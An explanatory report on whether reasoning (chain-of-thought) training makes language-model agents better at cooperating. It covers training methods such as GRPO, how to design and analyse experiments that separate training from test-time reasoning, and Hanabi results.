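# Chain-of-thought training and cooperation between language-model agents

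## Reasoning training, instruction tuning and two kinds of cooperation

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. A model that is given a goal, a list of permitted actions and a record of what has happened so far can also choose the next action, and people then call it an agent. Developers often put several agents to work on one job, so it matters how well the models behind them work together. Some models have been trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer or act. It is an open question whether this training makes them better partners for other agents than plainer training does, partly because "better partner" can mean two different things.

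Suppose two agents have to plan a route across a town divided by a river. Agent A has a map of the western half, and agent B has a map of the eastern half. They can't see each other's maps and can only exchange messages. They succeed only if they agree on a route that is open from end to end. A's map shows roads to two bridges, but on B's map the road from the northern bridge stops at a building site. If A proposes the northern bridge and B simply agrees, both fail. Experimenters have given real models a very similar task.

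To do better, A has to work out that B has information A lacks, and ask for it. B has to check the proposal against its own map and object. They also have to mean the same bridge by "the northern one", which is harder than it sounds if their maps use different labels. Partners make sure they mean the same thing by the same words through an exchange called grounding.

Before sending a message, an agent could do some of this work in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer or action. Agent A might write that its map is missing the eastern roads, that B has them, and that it should therefore start by asking B a question.

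### How the two kinds of training work

Both kinds start from a pretrained model, or base model, which has learned to continue text from a very large pile of web pages and books. A base model asked a question may well continue with three more questions. Instruction tuning fixes that. It is supervised training on example requests and good responses: developers take a request *x* and a response *y*, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions, written θ) so that the response becomes more probable. The quantity they push down is the next-token loss,

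$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the *t*-th token of the response and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. If the model gives probability 0.9 to the token that actually comes next, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss. At probability 0.1 it adds 2.30.

The term "instruction tuning" dates from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei and Bosma, 2021). Wei and Bosma tuned a model with 137 billion weights on more than 60 datasets phrased as instructions, then tested it on kinds of task that were not used in tuning. The tuned model beat the larger, untuned GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Developers now often follow instruction tuning with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Here, an instruction-tuned model is one that its developer released to respond directly, though its training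 data may also contain reasoning.

Reasoning training is training on written reasoning, and it takes two forms. Imitation uses the same loss as above, but *y* is now a long worked solution, usually from a stronger model, followed by the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, an automatic checker marks the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make whatever the successful attempts contained more likely. For mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it runs tests.

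The historical example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times, 16 times in DeepSeek's runs. Attempt *i* earns a reward $r_i$, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages by comparing each attempt with its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

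Here *G* is the number of attempts in the group and std is the standard deviation. Every token of attempt *i* has the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The full method also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

If a model makes four attempts at one problem and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With two right and two wrong, the advantages would be +1 and −1. With all four right or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are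 Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the strength of the update scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the model learns most from an evenly split group. They reported that on a collection of some 215,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, 44% of groups were all right or all wrong.

Dividing by the standard deviation is the contested step because it inflates the advantages on questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. For example, a lone success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of +3.87. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, leaves out the division for this reason. So "GRPO" in a model's description can refer to any of several slightly different methods, all of which compare attempts within a group.

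DeepSeek first applied the method to a base model with no instruction tuning, rewarding only correct answers and the proper layout of reasoning and answer. During training, this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its attempts also grew longer, and it began to re-examine earlier steps and try alternatives, though DeepSeek had supplied no worked examples of this. The base model had probably seen plenty of mathematical reasoning in its pretraining text. DeepSeek trained R1 itself in a longer process that alternated imitation with reinforcement learning, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

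Models can also learn to reason well by imitation alone. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, without using reinforcement learning. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on the same competition, while a model of that size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning but without the examples scored 47.0%. In this report, both methods count as reasoning training, and a reasoning model is any model trained with either method to reason at length, by default or on request.

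### Prompting, training and the thinking switch

When people say that a model "uses chain of thought", they can mean one of three things. A user may have asked for it by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the request, which doesn't change the model's weights. A developer may have trained the model on chains of thought, which changes the weights permanently, whatever the model writes on a given occasion. Or someone may have switched on a thinking mode in a model that has one. Prompting and switching on a thinking mode are both ways to get reasoning at test time, meaning that the model writes a chain of thought while someone is evaluating it, whatever its training.

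The switch is easiest to see in Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers' *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how thinking is on by default and how the software turns it off by placing an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply. The model has learned from examples to follow an empty section with a direct answer. Using the same weights, the largest Qwen3 model scored 85.7 on the 2024 AIME with thinking on and 40.1 with it off. On a test of following precise written instructions, it scored 83.4 with thinking on and 83.2 with it off.

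Switching off reasoning in a Qwen3 model doesn't undo the effects of reasoning training on its weights, so the switched-off model can't stand in for a model without that training. According to the summary in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Alibaba taught the large Qwen3 models to answer directly only after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and the smaller models then learned both modes from the large ones.

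In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained single agents on chains of thought for simulated household chores, science tasks and tool use. At each checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), they compared the action the model chose after reasoning with the one it chose when forced to act at once. Reasoning first gave better actions throughout, but both kinds of action improved and the gap between them stayed roughly the same. A good part of what the agents gained from training on chains of thought therefore showed up even when they wrote none.

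A different problem arises when a model never learned to answer without reasoning, because suppressing its reasoning also gives it an unfamiliar task. Olmo 3 comes in several lineages, each a series of successive checkpoints made from one pretrained model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) forced the models in the Think lineage to skip their reasoning. Accuracy fell by 18% on a set of school arithmetic problems and by 32% on geometry. Karouzos and colleagues note that the models were not trained to work this way, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar request.

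Product names also don't reliably indicate how much reasoning training a model has had. The Olmo 3 Instruct model starts from a checkpoint that had already been trained to imitate long reasoning traces. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), its developers kept that stage because it improved mathematics and code without making the outputs longer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a release with no thinking switch, writes more than 9,000 tokens per answer on AIME problems by default. A comparison of an "instruct" model with a "thinking" model may therefore involve two models that have both had a fair amount of reasoning training.

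### Coordinating and helping

The split map is a shared-goal task, in which all agents succeed or fail together. Neither agent has any reason to hold back, so when the pair fails, the cause is a misunderstanding, a bad plan or an error that nobody caught. The task therefore measures ability. A team may be same-model, made up of copies of one model, or mixed, made up of different models. A useful measure for same-model teams is the collaboration gap, which is the model's score alone with all the information minus the team's score when the information is split between its members. A model that solved 80% of whole maps alone, but only 50% when two copies held half a map each, would have a gap of 30 points. Subtracting the scores helps separate poor teamwork from poor map-solving, since a model that is bad at solving maps alone will also fail in a team.

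The incentives change if each agent earns points for its own early arrival and describing its half of the map takes time. Each agent then gains by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, but both arrive sooner if both describe their maps than if neither does. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. Cooperation is usually measured by the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which an agent takes the action defined as cooperative. Willingness to help also matters when an agent neither gains nor loses by helping, as when A has already arrived and B asks for directions.

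An agent that becomes more able to cooperate need not become more willing. Reasoning helps an agent choose actions that serve its aims. When each agent's aim coincides with the team's, better reasoning about consequences should serve both. In the dilemma the aims conflict, and an agent that reasons carefully about its own points will notice that it scores more by staying silent. A weaker reasoner might have described its map anyway, because instruction tuning instils a general habit of answering questions. Better reasoning could therefore lower the cooperation rate, but it doesn't have to. An agent that expects to meet the same partner tomorrow may reason its way to helping, and an agent whose aims include the partner's arrival has no conflict to resolve. A willing agent may also lack the ability to help. B, for example, may send a long and generous description of the eastern half that puts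 the building site on the wrong road.

### Three strengths of the claim

The mildest version of the claim is that agents with the same weights cooperate better when they can reason in writing before sending a message than when they must reply at once. The map shows why one might expect this. An agent with room to write can list what its partner can and cannot see, put the joint steps in order, and check the partner's answer against its own information before accepting it. How much this helps will depend on the task. Thinking raised Qwen3's score by about 46 points on competition mathematics but barely raised it on instruction following, and it isn't obvious which of the two a given team task resembles.

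A bolder version of the claim is that reasoning training helps teams. The gain must then come from the weights, and the comparison is with instruction-tuned models. The argument for this version is that room to write does little for a model that hasn't been trained to use it. DeepSeek drew 64 answers per problem from GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, and took the most common one. That raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, against 79.8% for R1 with a single attempt. R1-Zero also learned to re-examine steps and try other paths, which is roughly what B needs to do when A proposes the northern bridge. If the pattern that Liu and colleagues found in single agents also holds for agents working together, a trained agent might even choose better messages without stopping to reason. This version doesn't specify what the training consists of, so it would be true even if only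 training alongside partners worked.

The strongest version of the claim is that reasoning training on solo tasks, such as mathematics, carries over to cooperation with unfamiliar partners. This version also matters most in practice, because published training recipes mostly use solo problems. Alibaba's reasoning stage for Qwen3, for example, used 3,995 problems, each with its own checker. One argument for the claim is that deduction, planning and checking are general skills that transfer between subjects. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 base model by reinforcement learning on 5,000 mathematics problems, with almost no programming among them, and its score on a standard coding test rose from 58.5 to 82.9.

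The reward never depends on a partner. Each $r_i$ in the formula for the advantage comes from a checker that scores an attempt at a question, without taking in a partner's messages or counting a partner's success. An attempt that another agent could follow and correct gets the same reward as an incomprehensible one, provided the final answer matches. Imitation has a similar gap. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples average 1.0 rounds of conversation each, and the company warned that this might limit R1 in longer exchanges. Later training stages add other rewards. R1's final stage rewarded replies that a learned judge rated as helpful, and Qwen3's included tasks in which the model works with software tools over many turns. But a tool doesn't hold half of the map for the model to ask about, and the judge scores a reply without having to act on it.

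There is some evidence that this matters, though it comes from tests with no second agent. The mathematics training that Yin and colleagues gave their model also raised its score on a test of open-ended conversation, from 26.5 to 64.2. The same amount of training on chat requests, with a learned judge of quality in place of the checker, raised it to 79.4. Another model, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable problems, reached only 65.0. In DeepSeek's own figures, R1-Zero scored 46.6 at following written instructions, below its base model's 58.6, while its mathematics scores rose sharply. After the further stages of training, R1 scored 83.3. Skill at checkable problems and skill at doing what someone else asks can evidently grow at different rates, and one can even decline for a while as the other improves.

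There is more reason to doubt that reasoning training makes models more willing to help. Rewarding right answers could at least improve the inference and checking that agents need when they share a goal. But it does not teach a model what to do when another agent's gain is its own loss, so its behaviour in that case has to come from the rest of its training or from how its habits happen to generalise.

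## What would show that reasoning training caused a gain

If a pair of reasoning models solves more split maps than a pair of instruction-tuned models, that result fits all three versions of the claim. But the winning pair may simply have run on a better model to begin with. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary the training and the reasoning separately and keep everything else the same.

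The cleanest test uses two copies of one pretrained model. One copy gets instruction tuning and the other gets reasoning training, on the same prompts and with the same amount of computation. The experimenter tests each copy with reasoning on and with reasoning off, and runs each of these four tests twice, once with a single agent that holds the whole map and once with a same-model team that has to share it. Statisticians call this a crossed design because it combines every setting of each factor with every setting of the others.

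### Splitting a gain of 22 points

Here are invented scores for the team half of such an experiment, as percentages of maps solved.

| Training | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 40 | 48 |
| Reasoning training | 52 | 62 |

Someone who compares an ordinary chat model with an ordinary reasoning model sees only the jump from 40 to 62, a gain of 22 points. The other two cells show where it comes from. Starting from 40, switching reasoning on adds 8 points, and changing the training while leaving reasoning off adds 12. That makes 20. The last 2 points are the interaction, the extra benefit of having both:

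$$(62 - 52) - (48 - 40) = 2$$

Reasoning at test time is worth 10 points to the reasoning-trained model and 8 to the other one.

The weakest version of the claim is about the effect of turning reasoning on, which is 8 points for the model without reasoning training and 10 for the model with it. The stronger version is about the effect of training, which is 12 points with reasoning off and 14 with it on. One argument for the stronger version was that room to write does little for a model that hasn't learned to use it. If that were the main explanation, turning reasoning on would help the trained model much more than the untrained one, but in this example the difference is only 2 points. Two valid experiments on these models could also report quite different gains. Turning reasoning on in the trained model gives a gain of 10 points, while comparing the trained model with reasoning on to the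 untrained model with reasoning off gives 22.

None of this yet accounts for solo skill. Suppose the instruction-tuned model with reasoning off solves 70% of whole maps alone, and the reasoning-trained model with reasoning on solves 88%. The collaboration gap then shrinks only from 30 points (70 − 40) to 26 (88 − 62), so by this measure 18 of the team's 22 extra points match the rise in solo skill. The ratio of team score to solo score shows a larger improvement, from 0.57 to 0.70. Had it stayed at 0.57, a model that scores 88 alone would have scored about 50 in a team, so 12 of the 22 points go beyond what solo skill would predict.

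The ratio is the share of solo performance that remains when the information is split. Both the gap and the ratio can mislead when the solo score is low. A model that solves 10% of maps alone can't have a gap above 10 points, so a small gap may just mean that the model is weak, and the ratio becomes unstable. A third measure compares each team's score with the score expected if each agent had to get its own half right, independently and at the solo success rate. The expected scores are 49 (0.70 × 0.70) and 77 (0.88 × 0.88). The two teams fall short of these by 9 and 15 points, which would mean that teamwork got worse, the opposite of what the gap and the ratio suggest. The safest approach is therefore to publish the raw solo and team scores for every cell, and also to compare checkpoints from the two arms that have equal solo scores.

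Even then, a low team score may come from agents that won't share what they know. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separates this unwillingness from inability in a setting where agents lose nothing by helping.

### What the models bring to the test

The most obvious confound is a difference in base models, which can be controlled by starting both arms from the same weights. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) compared three reasoning models with different chat models on emotional support. The reasoning models scored about 2 points lower, and the researchers concluded that reasoning tuning harms a quality they called warm restraint. They then switched thinking on and off within the same model, in 11 cases, found no effect, and retracted the claim. The retraction is right about reasoning at test time, but the experiment can't settle whether the tuning did harm,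 because switching thinking off doesn't change the weights. As *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) points out, Claude with its thinking off is not the same as Claude's base model.

An "instruct" model that has already had reasoning training, such as Olmo 3 Instruct, biases the comparison in the opposite direction by shrinking the difference between the arms. The Allen Institute reports in *Olmo 3* that an intermediate 7-billion-weight version averaged 44.5 over ten benchmarks without the earlier stage of imitating reasoning traces and 47.8 with it. An experimenter can mostly avoid the problem by training the instruction arm from the base model. The institute put some reasoning traces into a late stage of pretraining, but it has released checkpoints from every stage, so the experimenter could start from an earlier one. Some work on repeated games instead compares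 successive checkpoints from one model's training, which keeps the pretrained model the same but lets the training data change at each stage.

The requirement of "same prompts and same compute" is hard to meet because training on reasoning takes more compute per prompt. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, ran something close to the training half of the crossed design. One large Qwen3 model answered every prompt twice, with reasoning on and off. Students built from the same base model then trained on either the direct answers or the reasoning plus answers. On open-ended mathematics, the student with 7 billion weights scored 45.0 after training on direct answers and 66.3 after training on reasoning. But the reasoning traces were 5 to 20 times longer, so training on the same prompts took far more compute. At equal training compute, the direct-answer students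 matched or beat the reasoning students in most comparisons.

Boizard and colleagues matched computation by letting the direct-answer student be a larger model. Researchers using a single pretrained model can't do that, and would have to give the instruction arm more prompts or more passes over the same ones. Matching prompts and matching computation are separate experiments, and both are worth running. If a team gain appears only when the prompts match, a developer might have got it more cheaply with extra instruction tuning.

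One of their results also bears on the strongest version of the claim, that reasoning training on solo problems transfers. When the training prompts were all mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 60.4 on general open-ended tasks after reasoning training and 66.5 after training on direct answers to the same prompts. Reasoning training's disadvantage was much larger in the smallest student and nearly disappeared at 14 billion parameters. These were solo benchmarks and all the training was by imitation, so the result doesn't cover teams or reinforcement learning. The paired data and several of the trained students are public on Hugging Face's *Scale or Reason* page, and a team experiment could start from them.

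A gain might also come from training data full of cooperative endings, which is harder to spot. Developers often keep only the reasoning traces from runs that succeeded, so a model trained on traces from a team game also sees thousands of examples of agents asking good questions and giving way at the right moment. It might copy those moves and learn nothing from the reasoning around them. The control is a third arm trained on the same games with the reasoning deleted, leaving only the messages and actions. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, needs this arm too.

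The choice of baseline can change the conclusion a great deal. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights to predict which research ideas would work better. Before training, the model scored 2.7% when it answered directly and 20.1% when it reasoned. Four versions with reasoning training scored between 56.5% and 67.5%, while a version trained on bare answers scored 63.4%. The best reasoning version scored 47 percentage points higher than the untrained model did when it reasoned, but only 4 points higher than the bare-answer version.

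For reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to reward answers that the model gives without reasoning. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) did this with models that read several candidate solutions and produce a final answer. The models performed almost as well without the reasoning step. However, the solutions they chose between already contained reasoning, so the loss might have been larger on a harder task.

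Better formatting can also look like better cooperation. An agent has to write its move in a form that the game software accepts, and one move the software can't read can make the whole team fail. In chess experiments, *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found that instruct models followed the format more reliably and scored higher than base models. Reasoning training doesn't necessarily improve formatting. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that it slightly reduced instruction-following, whether the training used imitation or reinforcement learning. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can let every model choose from a numbered list of legal moves, count the invalid replies in each arm, and add an arm that trains on format alone.

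*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that further fine-tuning can improve a reasoning model's answers while suppressing its ability to produce valid reasoning traces. For each cell labelled "reasoning on", researchers should therefore report the share of replies that contained a valid trace.

### What happens during the test

A model with reasoning on writes more tokens, and each token gives it more computation before it acts, regardless of the token's content. Experimenters can test whether this extra computation explains a gain by replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did so with agents that had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Background events kept changing the locks. The agent could see which file had changed but not whether it was now locked, so it had to work that out from the history.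 Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts when it answered directly and in about 2% when it reasoned first. Neither a row of dots as long as the reasoning nor reasoning the model had written for another episode reproduced the benefit, which suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered, at least in this task.

Filler is an imperfect control because it may be unfamiliar to the model. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when a model should intervene and when it should stay silent, filler changed more decisions than removing the reasoning did. Comparing filler with the first half of the real reasoning gave a fairer estimate of the content's effect. The partial reasoning moved decisions back towards those the model made with full reasoning, though the effect was modest.

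Settings that developers market as levels of reasoning effort can also change other things. In *DecisionPivot* (2026), GLM-5.3's score on paired test cases rose from 81.5% to 93.5% at a higher setting, but that setting also had a larger output budget and a different method of sampling words. Even at the lowest setting, the model wrote an average of 121 tokens of hidden reasoning per item. In a fair test, researchers would use the same sampling method and token limits in both arms and report how much the model wrote in each.

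"Reasoning off" needs checking even when the hidden section is empty, because a model can still reason in its visible answer. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics and science questions to three Qwen3 models with thinking off, and another model found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the replies. They also trained three copies of one base model, with results that show how much this can matter. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the copy that learned only direct answers scored 53.1% and wrote 430 tokens per reply, while the copy that learned both modes scored 77.4% with thinking off but wrote 2,971 tokens per reply.

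In the invented example, some of the 12 points credited to training could therefore come from reasoning that leaked into the agents' messages to their partners. A limit on message length would expose this but might also stop an agent from describing its map properly, so an experimenter would want results with and without the limit. Leaked reasoning also complicates the paired data from Boizard and colleagues, whose direct answers came from a much larger Qwen3 model with its reasoning off. If that model leaks reasoning into its answers as smaller Qwen3 models do, their instruction arm learned from some reasoning too.

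Same-model teams add another confound, because the partner changes whenever the model does. A small game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a lamp without losing points, but the two have never agreed on what the lamp means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which leaves the pair with 5 points if he guesses correctly. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used a lit lamp to mean "cat" and coordinated well with its own copy, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took a lit lamp to mean "dog".

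A team of copies can thus succeed through a shared habit that is useless with anyone else. To measure how well two different models *i* and *j* work together, Hayler and colleagues average over both ways of assigning the roles:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \frac{m_{ij} + m_{ji}}{2}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the average number of points the pair earns per game when model *i* takes the first role and model *j* the second, and $m_{ji}$ is the average with the roles swapped. As a control, the crossed design tests both arms with the same panel of partners, in both roles, using partners that neither arm met in training. The result could go either way. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option, removing the wall, more often, but in Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini it was associated with worse coordination, because the models more often assumed a convention that didn't exist.

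### Turns in one game are not independent samples

Fifty games of 20 turns each give 1,000 decisions, and it is tempting to treat them as 1,000 pieces of evidence. But if two agents misunderstand each other's bridge names on turn 2, they may go wrong on every turn after that. All 20 turns also share a map and a partner. A correction known as the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives for language-model tests, shows how much this matters:

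$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of turns per game, and ρ measures how similar the turns within a game are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 turns per game and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the 1,000 turns carry about as much information as 149 independent ones. If ρ were 1, each game would count as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes for grouped data in general.

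Suppose the measure is the share of good moves, and both arms are near 50%. Treating turns as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 points on the difference between the arms. Correcting for the dependence between turns raises the margin to about 11 points, so a training effect of 12 points would just exceed it, but an effect of 8 would not. The interaction would be undetectable because its margin combines the errors of four cells. An experimenter would need roughly 3,200 games in each cell to reduce the interaction's margin to 2 points.

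The usual remedy is to resample whole games. A computer draws games at random from the results, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) works this way, and *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) applied the same method to whole board-game matches. Mouseli and Moayedi resampled whole episodes and also started each numbered episode from the same state in every condition. Matching the starting states takes little effort and helps a lot, because the experimenter can compare conditions map by map and no condition gets easier maps by luck.

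Even matched games may overlap in other ways, such as by sharing agents. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) ran the same simulated agents alone and in groups across 36 combinations of model, topic and random seed. Combinations with the same seed shared agents, so the paper's statistical tests could show that an effect was consistent across those combinations, but not that it would generalise.

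More games also can't make up for too few training runs, because the claim is about the effect of training and each arm usually contains only one trained model. A second run with a different random seed might have scored several points higher or lower, however many games the first model played. *GYROval* makes a similar point about ranking models, where each model counts as one cluster. The standard correction needs about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Nobody is likely to train 50 pairs of models for this, but three runs per arm, each reported separately, would still be far more informative than one.

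### Where the gains appeared in single agents

Liu and colleagues have done much of this work for agents that act alone. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and a Llama model as a check, in three simulated environments. In ALFWorld, an agent does household chores described in text, such as cooling a tomato and putting it in the microwave. In ScienceWorld, it does experiments from an elementary-school curriculum. BFCL tests whether it calls the right software functions. Some models learned by imitating GPT-5.4's successful runs, including the reasoning, and others by reinforcement learning with GRPO.

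Liu and colleagues made the models act without reasoning first by starting their replies with the marker that opens an action. Over imitation training, these immediate actions and the reasoned ones matched the reference action more often, improving in parallel, and increasingly agreed with each other. If training had mainly taught the models to correct a poor first guess by reasoning, the reasoned actions should have improved faster.

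The lead of reasoned actions also didn't grow when the agents worked through whole unseen tasks. A whole run can succeed or fail for many reasons, so Liu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 compare the two actions at a single moment. It rated the reasoned action better about equally often at each checkpoint, and its judgments matched human ones in 93 of the 100 cases the researchers checked.

They then kept the model's prompt but replaced its reasoning with a randomly chosen trace, or the first part of one, that led to a different action. Later checkpoints stuck more often to the action that fitted the original prompt. This happened in all three environments and also under reinforcement learning.

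Liu and colleagues offer an explanation based on prompt length. An agent's prompt, which contains instructions, recent observations and past actions, is usually much longer than its reasoning. When the model produced an action, nearly 80% of its attention (how heavily it weights earlier tokens) fell on the prompt. Along one path through the network, a token's share of the training signal is proportional to its attention weight, so training would strengthen the direct route from prompt to action. Consistent with this, the agreement between reasoned and immediate answers barely rose on mathematics, medical and science questions, which have short prompts. But these tasks also differ in type, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

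If the action tokens strengthen the shortcut, training on fewer of them should weaken it. For a random 30% of the training examples, Liu and colleagues removed the loss on the final action and kept it on the reasoning:

$$L_{\text{CoT}} = -\sum_{t} M(t)\,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

This is the earlier next-token loss, where *p* is the prompt and *M(t)* is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for the rest. They masked the same share of examples in reinforcement learning, and the 4-billion-parameter model's score on unfamiliar kinds of household task rose from 0.44 to 0.52. The other gains on unfamiliar tasks, across both models and all three environments, ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. The lead of reasoned actions also grew in most of the household and science settings, but results for function calls were mixed. The models also no longer became less sensitive to swapped reasoning.

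Liu and colleagues tracked the equivalent of the invented table's bottom row over time and found that both cells rose together, but they didn't fill in the top row. All their models were trained on reasoning and actions together, so the better immediate actions may come largely from the actions in the examples and little from the reasoning. Training a comparison model on the same runs with the reasoning deleted would help settle this. They also acknowledge that the forced immediate action is only a rough indicator of what the model computes internally.

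Their swap test result seems to conflict with that of a similar test by Mouseli and Moayedi, who gave Qwen3-8B reasoning written for a history that differed in a single lock. The model followed that reasoning even when it contradicted its own history. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that the swaps were so different. A random trace from another household task may mention objects that aren't in the room, and an agent should ignore it. The lock task also requires the model to infer a fact that its prompt never states, whereas the next step in a household task is often fairly obvious. The split-map task is probably closer to the lock task, since neither agent's map contains the answer.

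### Adding a partner

In a multi-agent version of Liu and colleagues' experiment, the experimenter would have to force immediate replies, without reasoning, for both messages and actions, and do so for one agent at a time to see whose reasoning matters. The value of a message also becomes clear only later in the game. Their judge was given only the agent's own prompt, which is enough to assess a step in a chore but not to tell that a question about the northern bridge, for example, was the right one to ask. It would be better to save a game at some turn, generate the next message with and without reasoning, and play each version to the end several times with the same partner.

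A similar swap test would be needed for messages. An experimenter could change one fact in what the partner wrote, such as whether the northern bridge is open, and see whether the agent changes its route. A partner's messages are part of the prompt, so an agent that relies more on its prompt after training might respond better to what its partner has just written, but it might also stick to its first reading of its own map. Liu and colleagues' results are compatible with either outcome.

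## Shared-goal tasks with hidden information

The agents in the split-map task can send each other as many messages as they like. Players of the card game Hanabi also share a goal and each lack some of the information, but they can hardly talk. Two to five players try to build five fireworks, one in each colour, by playing cards numbered 1 to 5 in order. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5.

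On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or one number and points to every matching card in one teammate's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint and regains one with each discard. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when the lives run out, or one round after the deck runs out. The score is the sum of the highest cards reached in the five colours, so a perfect score is 25.

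### One hint seen from both sides

Suppose agent B's opening hand is red 3, yellow 1, white 3, blue 2 and white 1. Agent A can see these cards, but B cannot. The fireworks are all empty, so only 1s are playable.

If A hints "1", which points to the second and fifth cards, B can play either one straight away without guessing what A meant. A could instead hint "yellow", which points to a single playable card, but B would then know only its colour. Three of the ten yellow cards are 1s, so going by the card counts, B would have a 30% chance of playing it successfully. "White" is no better, since it points to two cards and only one is playable.

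B plays the second card, which is a yellow 1. A knows that the fifth card is white and so still safe to play. B knows only that it is a 1, and if it is also yellow, the players will lose a life when B plays it. Two of the 14 other 1s are yellow, so by counting alone the risk is about one in seven. B can estimate the risk better by considering that A saw both cards and would probably have been wary of pointing to two yellow 1s at once. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning about what others know, believe and intend "theory of mind".

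Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, put a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in A's seat with exactly this hand in view. The model wrote a long analysis but got the perspective wrong. It rejected the hint "1" as redundant because the hint would tell the partner something "which they already know", and it decided that nobody could play a card until a firework had been started. It finally hinted "3", which pointed to two cards that were no use yet.

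### Seventeen models and three prompts

In their main test, Ramesh and colleagues ran 17 models in same-model teams of two to five players, using ten fixed deck shuffles for each team size. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generally scored above 13, and the other models below 10. The best averaged between 15 and 18, close to the lower quartile of about 80,000 human games logged on the website BoardGameGeek. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can reach.

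The agents chose from a list of legal moves, which removes much of the formatting problem. But the reasoning models differed from the other models in many ways besides their training. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the clearest comparison because they share the same pretrained model. In two-player games with the simplest prompt, R1 scored 14.2, while V3 was in a group that generally scored below 10. Even this pair covers only two conditions of the crossed design, because R1 had both the extra training and the room to reason, and V3 had neither. Two of the Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off, but Ramesh and colleagues tested them only as reasoning models.

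The researchers used three prompts, named after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories:

- The Watson prompt gives the bare state of the game, including the visible hands and the hints so far.
- The Sherlock prompt adds strategic advice, instructions to calculate probabilities, and a list from the game software of what each card could still be.
- The Mycroft prompt takes that list away, and the agent has to keep its own notes from turn to turn.

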